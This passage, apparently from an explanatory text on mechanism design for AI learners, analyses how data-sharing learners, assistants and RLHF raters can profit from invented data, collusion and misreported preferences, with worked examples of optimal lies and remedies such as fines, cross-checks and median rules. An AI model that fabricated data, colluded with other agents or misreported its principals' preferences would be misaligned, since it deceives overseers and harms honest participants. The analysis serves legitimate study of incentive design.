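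Competitors may also object to a rule that helps their rivals catch up. In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026), firms declare how much data they hold. The firm that declares the most receives enough data to perform as well as it would with the whole pool. Each other firm receives only enough to keep the ratio of its performance to the leader's unchanged. Suppose accuracy is one minus the error in the example, and two firms hold 10 and 5 answers. The larger firm's accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.93, and the smaller firm's rises from 0.80 to 0.83, although the whole pool would have raised it to 0.93.

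Rules that reward the quantity of data depend on the data being genuine, as Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) also assumes genuine data in proving that data exchange can be truthful and Pareto-efficient (nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off), and leaves fabrication to future work.

### Invented data

Suppose the four learners return the pooled data only to those that submit at least five answers. A learner can then make up five answers, receive the 15 genuine ones and discard its own. Its error is 0.067, the same as it would be without the rule. The others are worse off than if it had submitted nothing, because they can't tell which answers are false. If the made-up answers are all one standard deviation too high, each honest learner's error doubles from 0.05 to 0.1.

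A simple check for implausible data won't stop this, because a learner can collect one or two genuine answers and generate the rest to resemble them. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each contribution with the others' and return worse data to a learner whose contribution differs more. They assume that all the learners draw from the same normal distribution, with a known variance and the same cost per sample, and that none has any prior information about the average. With more than four learners, their mechanism works as follows:

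1. Each learner submits a dataset, which may be genuine or invented.
2. For each learner, the mechanism draws a small random sample from the others' data and returns it unaltered.
3. It calculates the difference between the average of the learner's submission and the average of this sample.
4. It adds random noise to the rest of the others' data before returning them. The variance of the noise is α² times the squared difference, where α is a constant that depends on the number of learners, the variance of the answers and the cost per answer.
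5. The learner estimates the average from its own data and the returned data, giving less weight to the noisy answers.

With 25 learners, the recommended contribution is two answers each, the unaltered sample also contains two answers, and α² is about 2.8. The noise has a variance of about 2.8 on average for an honest learner, but about 26 for a learner that submits invented answers whose average is 3 away from the sample's. The 46 noisy answers the dishonest learner receives then carry less information than two clean ones. Its error is about 0.27, and it would have done better alone.

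Chen and colleagues prove that honest collection is a Nash equilibrium, that every learner does at least as well as it would alone, and that the joint cost is at most twice the minimum. The table gives the figures for 25 learners in the running example.

| Arrangement | Total answers | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each learner works alone | 250 | 5.0 |
| Plain pooling | 10 | 2.6 |
| Accuracy shaping | 495 | 5.0 |
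| Cross-checking with noise | 50 | 1.85 |
| Minimum | 50 | 1.0 |

Cross-checking gets the learners to collect the ideal number of answers. The remaining loss comes from the noise, which honest learners also receive because two small samples differ by chance. With four learners or fewer, the mechanism pools the data, so the joint cost in the original example stays at 0.5. The loss almost disappears if learners must use the estimate the mechanism gives them, but makers of competing assistants could hardly enforce that on each other.

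The assumption that learners have no prior information is doubtful when they are learning human preferences. A language model trained on human writing already has some idea of how warm people like a room, so its invented answers could pass the comparison more easily than the proof implies.

Comparing averages is also risky when learners have prior information. Suppose a learner asks two people whether they prefer brief answers, and both say yes, so the average in its data is 1. If its prior puts the true share nearer one half, its best estimate might be two thirds. Adding one invented "no" changes its average to exactly two thirds, which will usually be closer to the others' data. A rule that rewards similar averages would therefore reward the learner for inventing data.

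In *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found this problem in simulations with yes-or-no data. To score a learner, their own rule picks one of the other learners' data points at random. It then uses the learner's submission and a publicly known prior to calculate the best prediction of what fraction of the others' remaining data lies at or below that point. The learner's loss is the squared error of this prediction, and the coordinator bases payments or access to data on the loss. Since the rule already makes the best possible use of genuine data, altering the data can't improve the prediction on average.

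Clinton and colleagues prove that honesty is an exact Nash equilibrium under this rule, for any distribution that all the learners share. Submitting extra genuine data lowers the expected loss if those data are informative. The rule doesn't guarantee any particular total cost, which depends on how the coordinator turns losses into rewards.

For text and images, a realistic prior is hard to specify, so they also give a simpler version that compares the data directly. They prove that no lie can lower the expected loss by more than a small amount ε. This guarantee is weak, because ε is at least as large as the loss an honest learner expects. A loss can't be negative, so no lie could lower the expected loss by more than that anyway.

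The evidence for the simpler version is therefore mostly experimental. In one test, a learner with 500 genuine questions from a reading-comprehension dataset added 500 imitations written by a language model. Its average loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. With 2,500 genuine questions and as many imitations, the loss rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005. Adding invented pictures of flowers also raised the loss. The three standard statistical tests used for comparison penalised these forgeries too, so the experiments don't show that the new rule detects more. The language model had only about a billion parameters, and a larger one might write better imitations.

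People may disagree about whether generated data count as false. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) presents what it calls the first mechanism that provably ensures both that contributors are truthful and that their rewards reflect the value of what they contribute. It classes helpful synthetic data as truthful because they can add knowledge. This makes sense if the aim is an accurate model of diseases. It makes less sense for a pool meant to record what people want, because a model's guesses at their answers may be accurate today but hide it when people later change their minds.

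These rules can all make honesty an equilibrium, but not a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that in its model of a data market, no mechanism can make collecting data a dominant strategy. If nobody else has collected any data, there are no genuine data to check a contribution against, so a contributor does best to collect nothing.

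Even an honest equilibrium is inefficient in this model. Total cost would be lowest if the contributor with the lowest cost per data point collected all the data, but at least two contributors have to collect data so that the mechanism can check one against the other. The resulting loss is at least the difference between the two lowest costs per data point.

### Rivals that benefit from each other's errors

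A free-rider harms others only as a side effect of saving money. A company may also want its competitors to have bad models. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, give each learner the reward

(average squared error of the other learners) − λ × (its own squared error),

where λ measures how much it cares about its own accuracy compared with damaging the others'. The learners already have their data, so collection costs play no part. Each sends its average to a server, which returns the average of all the messages.

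A learner can add random noise to the message it sends the server and later subtract that noise from the server's result, so that the noise harms only the other learners. As long as the others give the result any weight, the learner gains by adding more noise. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no Nash equilibrium in which every learner's distortion is finite. Sharing becomes useless, even though all the learners could have benefited from it.

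Their main remedy is a fine. Each learner pays C times the squared difference between its message and the average message, and the server divides each fine equally among the other learners. With four learners, suppose one adds noise with a variance of 16 to its message. This raises each rival's expected error by 1, which is worth 1 to the learner. Its expected fine, minus what it receives from the others' fines, rises by 8C. Lying is therefore unprofitable if C exceeds 1/8. For N learners, the condition is C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1).

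Under this rule, honesty is a Nash equilibrium. Honest learners pay nothing on average, and their errors are as small as under full cooperation. The proof assumes that the learners value money and accuracy on the same scale.

Dorner and colleagues also give a version without money, in which the server adds more noise to its reply the further a learner's message is from the average. In the example with five answers each, λ = 1 and C = 0.25, each learner's error is 0.08, compared with 0.05 under full cooperation and 0.2 if they didn't share.

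The original proof of this version contained an error, discovered during an attempt to formalise the paper in Lean, a proof-checking program, using a language model. A learner that relies entirely on its own data is unaffected by noise in the server's reply, so it can send unlimited noise without penalty. The corrected theorem assumes that no learner can give its own data more than a certain weight, about 40 per cent with the numbers above. A higher C raises this limit towards 100 per cent, but also adds more noise to honest learners' results. The monetary fine doesn't need this assumption.

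For models trained over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues prove that large enough fines keep the noise below any chosen level. This result covers only random noise that each learner plans in advance. It doesn't cover a learner that consistently pushes the model in one direction, as a company might if it wanted its rivals to believe that people prefer long answers.

They tested the fines on models that classify handwritten characters and the sentiment of tweets. A third of the contributors added noise, but once the fine was high enough, they did best by adding almost none. This held even though the models didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Honest contributors paid little. On the handwriting task, 90 per cent of them paid less than 0.006 on average, whereas heavy noise had raised the model's loss by 0.042.

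These rules depend on a server that all the learners trust to apply them. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) addresses learning without a server, where participants exchange updates directly. It reports that no earlier method was known to encourage honesty effectively in this setting.

### Collusion

The equilibria hold only against a learner that deviates alone, and small groups can break both the fine and the cross-check.

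Suppose two of the four learners in Dorner and colleagues' game secretly agree to report 4 degrees too high. The average of the four messages rises by 2 degrees. Apart from chance differences, every message is now 2 degrees from the average, so all four learners pay the same fine and receive the same amount back. The colluding pair subtract the error from their own results, while both honest learners are wrong by 2 degrees. A higher fine would not help, because the fine and the repayment cancel out at any level of C. If three learners colluded, the honest one would end up paying them.

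Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest equilibria exist, but they argue that these are hard to coordinate on and give a lower total reward. This is plausible for strangers who have to guess each other's behaviour, but two companies with a private agreement can coordinate easily and may not care about the total reward.

Under the cross-check with 25 learners, a pair can save money by collecting two answers between them and both submitting the same two. Each saves 0.01 and loses only about 0.002 in accuracy from the duplicated data. One company could do this alone if it could register two learners. Chen and colleagues also mention a family of equilibria in which every learner adds the same constant to its data and subtracts it from its estimate. The learners lose nothing, but an outsider who used the pool would get the wrong average.

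Checks against the pool also assume that most of the pool is honest. If a coalition supplied most of the data, Clinton and colleagues' rule would measure honest learners against the coalition's fabricated data.

### Learners with different users

People's preferences differ, and learners often serve different people. A rule that treats disagreement as a sign of dishonesty can therefore punish a learner for reporting its users' preferences correctly.

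Suppose three learners have users who like a room at 21 degrees, and the fourth has users who like 17. The average of their honest reports is 20, so the fourth learner's report is 3 degrees from the average and each of the others is 1 degree from it. With C = 0.2, the fourth learner pays 1.6 more than it receives, and each of the others receives about 0.53 more than it pays.

Dorner and colleagues allow for different populations only in a limited sense. In their model, each learner's users differ at random from the overall average, which every learner wants to estimate. Before a learner knows anything about its users, it expects its payments to cancel out. Once it knows its users are unusual, it can reduce its fine by reporting 18 or 19. The proof excludes this by assuming that learners don't use other information about the overall average to adjust their messages. A real learner might do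 so, and its users' preferences would then be partly missing from the pool.

Many assistants need to learn what their own users prefer, which makes pooling less useful. In the running example, suppose each of the four learners contributes five answers and uses the average of all 20. If one learner's users differ from everyone else's by d standard deviations, its estimate is off by a further 0.75d, and it would do better alone if d were above about 0.42. Under the cross-check with 25 learners, a learner whose users differed by two standard deviations would also get back data with five times as much noise, even though it had contributed honestly.

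*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) uses a more flexible model, in which agents can value the pooled data differently. Each agent's net payoff is the value it gets from the data, minus its collection cost, plus any payment. The model assumes that more data never reduce this value for any agent. For preference data, this is realistic only if a learner can tell whose answers it is using and ignore the irrelevant ones.

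Labels could meet that condition by letting the mechanism compare each learner only with others that have similar users. But colluders can dominate smaller groups more easily, and learners could choose whichever label suited them.

### Competing for human attention

In *Fleet-DAgger*, a central rule assigns a few human supervisors to many robots. A supervisor can control a robot remotely or, if it has failed completely, reset it. The robots learn by imitating the supervisors' actions, which is simpler than inferring the preferences behind them.

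The rule gives every robot a priority score based on its situation and the current control policy. Supervisors stay with a robot for a minimum time and then move to the unassisted robot with the highest score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free. The version that performed best gives top priority to robots that have failed, then to those that are uncertain what to do, then to those at risk of failing. At the start of training it ignores failed robots, because a supervisor's time is better spent giving demonstrations than resetting robots that will soon fail again.

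The measure of success is the return on human effort,

(M/N) × (total reward of the fleet) / (1 + total human time),

where M is the number of supervisors and N the number of robots. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the best rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The supervisors in the simulations were themselves trained programs. With four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. One reason was that people chose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which made the robots uncertain even when they didn't need help.

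Robots in this fleet have no reason to exaggerate their urgency. They all use the same control policy, every correction improves that policy for all of them, and the central rule calculates the scores itself. Competing firms would have a reason to exaggerate if the supervisors' employer relied on scores that each firm's software reported, because a false claim of urgency would carry no penalty.

Suppose three firms each want the next hour of a supervisor's time, which is worth 10 to firm A, 6 to firm B and 3 to firm C. If the supervisor goes to whichever reports the greatest need, all three will report the maximum. Choosing among them at random then produces an average value of about 6.3, compared with 10 if they had reported honestly.

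In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, A wins, pays 6 and gains 4. B could win by bidding 11, but it would pay 10 for something worth 6. A would still pay 6 if it bid 8, and it would lose the hour if it bid less than 6. The rule is therefore strategyproof. This is possible because a firm's bid concerns only its own benefit, which nobody has to verify, whereas shared data are useful only if they are true.

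The same principle works for 10 supervisors if each firm wants at most one. The 10 highest bidders win, and each pays the eleventh-highest bid. Under this rule, a firm that wants several could gain by asking for fewer, since that might lower the price of those it still buys. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction would prevent this.

An auction works less well if the firms share what their robots learn. Suppose helping A's robot would be worth 10 to A and nothing to the others, while helping B's robot would be worth 6 to B and 3 each to A and C, whose robots could learn from the correction. Helping B's robot would be worth more in total, at 12, but A would still win if it bid 10. A's best bid would also no longer be 10, because A would gain 3 even if it lost to B, so winning would be worth only 7 more than losing. B and C would likewise have a reason to bid less and hope to free-ride on a correction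 that someone else paid for.

The auction is also open to collusion. If B agreed not to bid, A would pay 3 instead of 6, and the two could split the saving. Bids also measure willingness to pay, so a rich owner with a minor request can outbid a poor owner with an emergency. Giving every learner an equal budget of credits would reduce that advantage. But a learner that can't use its credits for anything else has no reason to save them, so its bids would no longer show how much it needs the help.

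## Misreporting preferences to a learning system

When several people's assistants take part in one decision, each reports what its principal wants, and a rule turns the reports into an outcome. A loyal assistant then has an incentive to misreport whenever doing so would get its principal a better outcome, just as a voter can sometimes do better by not voting for their favourite. These false reports are harder to catch than falsified data about the world, because nobody can check a stated preference against an independent fact.

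Suppose three people share an office, and their assistants report how bright they want the lights on a scale from 0 to 1. The three people's ideal levels are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If the lights are set to the average of the reports, honest reports set them to 0.5. The third assistant can raise this to about 0.53 by reporting 1, which brings the lights closer to its principal's ideal.

In response, the first assistant can report 0, and the second can report 0.2 to bring the average to exactly 0.4, its principal's ideal. The three reports form a Nash equilibrium. The lights are set to 0.4, and the log contains 0, 0.2 and 1, none of which matches the true preference of the person it is recorded for.

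If the lights follow the median (the middle report), honest reports also set them to 0.4. The third assistant can change the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which would make the room darker. The first can change it only by reporting more than 0.4, which would make the room brighter. The second already has the brightness it wants. Honesty is best for each assistant whatever the others report, so the median rule is strategyproof and the log is now correct.

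The median does not depend on how far the other two people are from the middle. If each person's discomfort is the square of the distance from their ideal point, the total is 0.29 at the median and 0.26 at the average of the honest reports. In this example, using the median to get honest reports means accepting that small loss.

Ruth and Karl give only two reports, so there is no middle one, but adding a fixed third number, 21, solves this. The median of Ruth's 19, the fixed 21 and Karl's 23 is 21, and Ruth's assistant can't lower it by reporting 15 instead. Both are then two degrees from their favourite temperature every evening, whereas the coin toss left one of them four degrees off. However, whoever chooses the fixed number has some power over the result, since a fixed 19 would always give Ruth her way.

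### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that rules like the median are rare. His theorem concerns procedures in which every participant has a dominant strategy. Such a procedure must either let one participant decide alone or allow no more than two outcomes, provided that

- the participants may have any preferences at all over the outcomes;
- the procedure doesn't use chance;
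- the participants care only about the outcome, so they make no payments and bear no cost for what they say.

In a vote among three options, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In one such vote, four people want A, three want B, and two want C but prefer B to A. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes. If the two supporters of C vote for B instead, B wins by five to four. With only two options, nobody could gain by voting for the one they like less.

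In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to procedures that use chance. If such a procedure gives no one a reason to misreport, it must be a lottery over procedures that allow only two outcomes and procedures in which one participant chooses from a menu. The coin toss between Ruth's and Karl's reports is a lottery over procedures of the second type.

The median rule does not meet the first condition because it requires preferences to be single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite point and likes alternatives less the further they are from it on either side. It meets the other conditions, since it allows any brightness between 0 and 1, gives nobody sole control and involves no payments.

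Suppose the third person likes a bright room for reading or a dim one for watching a screen, and dislikes anything in between. Their favourite is 0.9, their second choice is 0.2 and they can't stand 0.4. Their assistant can now gain by reporting 0.2 instead of 0.9, which makes the median 0.2. An assistant that learns about many features of a home or a conversation at once will often encounter preferences with more than one peak.

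### One robot with several principals

In a multi-principal assistance game, one robot serves several people whose preferences may conflict, and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. The people demonstrate what they want. Fickinger and colleagues point out that these demonstrations work like votes. If people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstration itself, Gibbard's theorem applies.

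The best lie can be easy to find. One common method pools everyone's demonstrations and makes the robot reproduce their average features, such as the time spent in each part of a room. If N people take part and one of them wants the average to be x, that person should demonstrate

N × x − (the sum of the others' features),

or come as close to it as possible. In the thermostat game this gives 2 × 19 − 23 = 15, exactly what Ruth's assistant reported. In a second paper from 2020, Fickinger and colleagues prove that a person can compute the best demonstration in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Computational difficulty therefore offers no protection, although the calculation does assume that the liar knows what the others will demonstrate.

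The first paper also studies a setting in which lying is costly, the bandit apprentice game. (Its name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits.) It works as follows:

1. Several options are available, and each person knows what each option is worth to them.
2. The robot lets each person choose an option T times. The person receives the reward, and the robot sees the choice but not the reward.
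3. The robot then chooses one option itself, aiming for the highest total reward.

Suppose someone values their favourite option at 0.6 and the next best at 0.4. Each insincere choice gives them at least 0.2 less than their favourite would, and the robot's final choice can't be worth more than 0.6 to them. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if the number of choices each person makes, T, exceeds 0.6/(0.2 × (1 − γ)), anyone who chooses their favourite less than a fraction γ of the time would do better to choose it every time. For γ = ½, seven choices each are enough.

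Their voting rule builds on this result. The robot counts each person's most frequent choice as a vote and picks the option with the most votes. To cast a false vote, a person who makes seven choices must make at least four of them insincerely, which loses them 0.8 and can't gain them more than 0.6. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, even though there can be more than two options and nobody is a dictator.

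The number of choices needed depends on how many times the robot acts afterwards. If it acted 1,000 times on what it had learned, a person could gain up to 600 by voting falsely, and each person would have to make about 6,000 choices first. Most people want an assistant because it will act far more often than they have to instruct it.

Honest choices may also reveal too little. If three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person chooses it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose carrying out a person's choice only the first time they make it. An impatient person will then go through the options from best to worst, and the robot learns their whole ranking. Rankings still don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the worst case, the ratio of the best possible total to the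 mechanism's expected total grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

The second paper generalises the cost of lying. Each person maximises

β × (reward from their own work) + (reward from the robot's actions),

where β is the weight of their own work. A mechanism is collegial if people obtain enough of their reward through their own actions. If all rewards are whole numbers no greater than M, and β is greater than M, Fickinger and colleagues prove that everyone has a dominant strategy under any rule the robot might use. The reason is easiest to see with a single action. A dishonest one loses at least 1 in the person's own work, which counts as β, and the robot's response can't be worth more than M. This escapes the third condition of Gibbard's theorem, because people now care about what they demonstrate as well as about the outcome.

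A smaller β still reduces the incentive to lie. In an example with three voters and three options, where ties are broken at random, one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If one of the other voters votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third, an honest vote leads to a three-way tie worth 0.33 to her on average. Voting for her second choice makes it win, which gains her 0.07. If she also had to live with her own vote at β = 1, she would lose 0.1 by lying, which is more than the 0.07 she gains. Across all possible preferences in this example, the share of voters who could gain by lying falls from a third to a ninth.

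In a grid simulation, however, the strategic person became honest only when β exceeded about 100. A collegial mechanism is therefore most reliable when the robot adds little to what people do themselves.

The paper's real example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from users' tweets, and in less than a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences for the people who make them.

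Both papers model one robot and many people. If a separate learner represents each person, Gibbard's theorem still holds, because it does not require the participants to be human. The formula for the best lie also holds, and a learner can use it more easily than a person can. The sacrifice involved in lying is not automatically preserved, however, since an assistant that only sends a number does no work and gives up nothing.

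A designer could add such a penalty. Suppose the living room is set to the average of the temperatures that the two assistants choose for Ruth's and Karl's bedrooms. Each degree of exaggeration by Ruth's assistant makes her bedroom a degree too cold but moves the living room only half a degree in her favour. Honesty is then her assistant's best strategy whatever Karl's assistant does, as long as Ruth cares more than half as much about her bedroom as about the living room.

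### Lying to one's own agent

In the standard assistance game, Ruth has no reason to mislead her assistant, because they share a payoff. She may have a reason if the assistant faces other learning systems. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who enter their preferences or costs into software agents, such as the bidding programs that advertisers use. The agents then play a game against each other many times. Each agent uses a no-regret algorithm, so in the long run it does about as well as the best fixed action would have done.

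The users' choice of what to tell their agents is itself a game, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game. Each user's payoff is the long-run average result, measured by that user's true preferences. The meta-game is called manipulation-free if all users telling their agents the truth is a Nash equilibrium. Kolumbus and Nisan analyse three classes of games.

The first class is dominance-solvable games, in which repeatedly ruling out actions that are always worse leaves only one result. The following constructed example has the same structure as theirs. Ruth's robot decides whether to clean the kitchen, and Karl's decides whether to cook for one or two. Ruth's payoff comes first.

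| | Karl's robot cooks for one | Karl's robot cooks for two |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's robot cleans** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Ruth's robot doesn't clean** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Whatever Karl's robot does, Ruth gets 1 more if her robot doesn't clean. If she tells her robot the truth, it learns never to clean, Karl's robot learns to cook for one, and Ruth and Karl each get 2. If she claims to value a clean kitchen much more than she does, her robot always cleans, Karl's robot learns to cook for two, and Ruth gets 3 and Karl 4. The lie commits her robot to an action it would otherwise abandon, much as a Stackelberg leader commits to an action by moving first. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if a player with a dominant strategy would do better by committing to a different action, that player has a reason to lie, provided they can misreport enough of their payoffs to their agent.

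The second class is Cournot competition, in which two firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price. In the paper's example, the price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each firm's true cost is 0.5 per unit.

| Cost each firm tells its agent | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.5 (the truth) | 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| First says 0.375, second says 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
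| Both say 0.4 (the equilibrium) | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its agent produce too much, and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. When both firms do this, both are worse off, though their customers pay less. In some cases a firm with lower costs can drive its rival out of the market this way and profit from the lie even at equilibrium.

In the third class, opposing-interests games, one player wants the two actions to match and the other wants them to differ. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, truthful users get 1/5 and 1/3. If only the first user lies, it can raise its payoff to 1/3, and if only the second lies, it can get 2/5. At the equilibrium of the meta-game, both lie and their payoffs are again 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the same happens in every two-by-two game of this class.

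Users can gain by lying in all three classes because the other user's agent adapts to what the liar's agent does. If the other agent won't change its behaviour, lying can't help. Karl, for example, can't benefit from it if the other robot will never clean, whatever his own robot does. The Cournot game is manipulation-free only if a firm would produce nothing when both are truthful, or if neither has production costs.

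The second-price auction was strategyproof for firms that bid directly for a supervisor's time, but in a companion paper Kolumbus and Nisan show that it loses this property when users bid repeatedly through no-regret agents. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, users of such agents come to prefer telling them the truth. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) addresses the problem with auctions in which an honest bid is strictly better than any other, so that agents that favour whatever has worked best so far soon learn to bid honestly. A user's potential gain from misinforming such an agent shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies agents that can also pay each other.

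The users in these models lie because their agents don't foresee how the other agents will react. If Ruth's robot understood that cleaning would teach Karl's robot to cook for two, she could tell it the truth and it would clean anyway. Users would therefore have one less reason to mislead a more sophisticated learner, but that learner would be better at misleading the others. The agents in the proofs also receive their users' preferences as direct inputs. A learner that infers preferences from behaviour is harder to deceive, because its user has to act out the lie.

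### Keeping up a false profile

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much learning from behaviour protects a system against misreported preferences. In its example, an authority pays people to cycle and offers more to those who are less inclined to. A keen cyclist could pretend to prefer driving in order to get a larger payment. Earlier models assumed that the authority believes the profile a person reports. In this paper, the authority infers the profile from the person's past choices, so the cyclist would have to keep driving to be offered more.

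People choose somewhat randomly in this model, with better options more likely. The net benefit of imitating a false profile r at time t is

(gain from better offers) − (cost of making choices one doesn't like).

Araldo and colleagues prove that the gain is at most

R × √((t − 1) × D / 2).

R is the difference in the imitator's expected reward between the best and the worst offers. D measures how much the person's choice in one round can help to tell the two profiles apart, so it is small if honest people and imitators behave almost alike. If the cost of imitation is never less than C per round, imitation can't pay in any round before

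t = 1 + (2/D) × (C/R)².

For example, if C is half of R and D is 0.02, imitation can't be worthwhile in the first 25 rounds. If D is 0.08, this is guaranteed for only the first seven rounds. For a given cost of imitation, an authority that learns slowly is therefore better protected, but it also takes longer to give honest people the right offer.

The formula gives no guarantee for later rounds, but lying doesn't necessarily become profitable then. Araldo and colleagues also simulated travellers using data on how people in London choose between cycling, public transport and driving. Travellers lost more than they gained from imitation when the authority had to learn from behaviour, but gained more than they lost when it believed reported profiles at once.

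This work concerns one authority and one person, and its assumptions suit people better than AI systems. It assumes that a manipulator picks one false profile and sticks to it, because people can't carry out complex long-term plans. An AI system acting for someone might imitate a driver until the offers improved and then start cycling. It would give up much less by manipulating the authority, and the bound would no longer apply.

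### Raters who want to steer a model

In RLHF, raters are usually unaffected by their choices when they compare answers, so they lose nothing by giving a false rating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to influence the model that a company trains on their ratings. Each rater controls only their own ratings, unlike the people who rig votes on rating platforms.

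They assume that a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, where the weights are the rater's preference parameter θᵢ. The company estimates the weights from the ratings and trains the model to maximise the average reward. The numbers in the following example are theirs, and the feature names are added here. Rater 1 cares only about brevity and rater 2 only about sources.

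| | Brevity | Sources | Rater 1's reward | Rater 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

If the ratings are honest, the model learns to give answer A, which has the higher total. But rater 1 can rate answers as if including sources made an answer worse by as much as brevity makes it better. Answer A then appears to be worth 0 to rater 1, so the apparent totals are 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and the model learns to give answer B. Compared with honest rating, rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5.

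One strategic rater among many can do much more damage by exaggerating a feature that nobody cares about. If an answer this rater slightly prefers has a lot of that feature, the false ratings can outweigh everyone else's honest ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the average reward under one existing method can fall from almost the maximum to almost nothing.

They also prove that, with k raters and no restriction on their preferences, any strategyproof RLHF method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case. The proof treats the model's possible answers as options in an election and applies Gibbard's theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must let one rater decide, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among such rules. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten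 have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Following one rater, even one picked at random, produces a total reward of 1, while the shared second choice would produce 9.9.

This is a worst case, and a method can do better if preferences have more structure. The algorithm that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, builds on the median rule. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's observed choices most probable.) It works in four steps:

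1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's comparisons.
2. Surround each estimate with a range of weights that the data don't rule out.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and repeat this for every combination of weights within the ranges.
4. Choose the policy with the best result under the least favourable of these medians.

If the company knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be a dominant strategy. Because it has to estimate them, a rater may still gain a little by lying, but with high probability no more than a constant times

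κ × √(d/n),

apart from a logarithmic term. Here n is the number of comparisons per rater, d is the number of features, and κ is smaller the better those comparisons cover everything the model might do. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

The bound on how far the model falls short of the best possible average reward has two parts. As the number of raters, k, increases, the first part shrinks in proportion to √(d/k) and the second grows in proportion to k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons from each rater. If the company doubles the number of raters, it needs four times as many comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second part constant.

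These guarantees depend on the strong assumption that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Raters then disagree only about whether an answer should have more or less of a feature, and the algorithm settles each question separately. Each question has only two possible answers, so nobody can gain by lying about it. The assumption doesn't hold in the example with answers A and B, where the model can be briefer only by leaving out sources. Many real disagreements about a model's answers involve such trade-offs.

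The median can also overrule a minority with strong preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of raters give brevity a weight of 0.1 and the other 40 per cent give it −1. The median is 0.1, so the model becomes as brief as possible, although the average weight is −0.34 and longer answers would produce a higher total across raters. The algorithm approaches the best policy as raters are added, as the paper claims, only if the median approaches the average. This happens if tastes are spread evenly around the average, but if the 60–40 split in this example persisted, adding raters would not close the gap.

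Raters may still exaggerate the strength of their preferences under this algorithm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no dominant strategy misstates the direction of a preference, and that exaggerating its strength doesn't weaken their guarantee for the model. But a second company that trained on the same ratings could misjudge how much people care.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces the problem in ordinary RLHF, too, to misreporting of how strongly raters prefer an answer. If raters can misstate only which answer they prefer, not how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that takes a separate vote on each issue. The difference is small if raters have a clear preference on every question the model will face.

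### Paying for influence

Payments offer another way to avoid Gibbard's theorem, because participants then care about money as well as the outcome. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward function, and the company maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

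Without payments, honesty is rarely a group's best strategy. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group values some answers more than others and gives every answer a positive value, it can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. The trained model is then less likely to give that answer. The reports become more extreme than the real preferences, as the third assistant's did when it asked for a brightness of 1.

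Their remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment to this setting, charging each group for the loss that its report causes the others. The brevity example shows how this works if we ignore the penalty for changing the model. When both raters are honest, the model gives the answer that is best for rater 2, so rater 1 pays nothing. If rater 1 lies to obtain answer B, rater 2 loses 0.5 and rater 1 pays 0.5. The lie leaves rater 1 with 0.25, compared with 0.5 for honesty. Rater 2 pays 0.25 even when both are honest, because without her the model would have given answer B, which is worth 0.25 more to rater 1.

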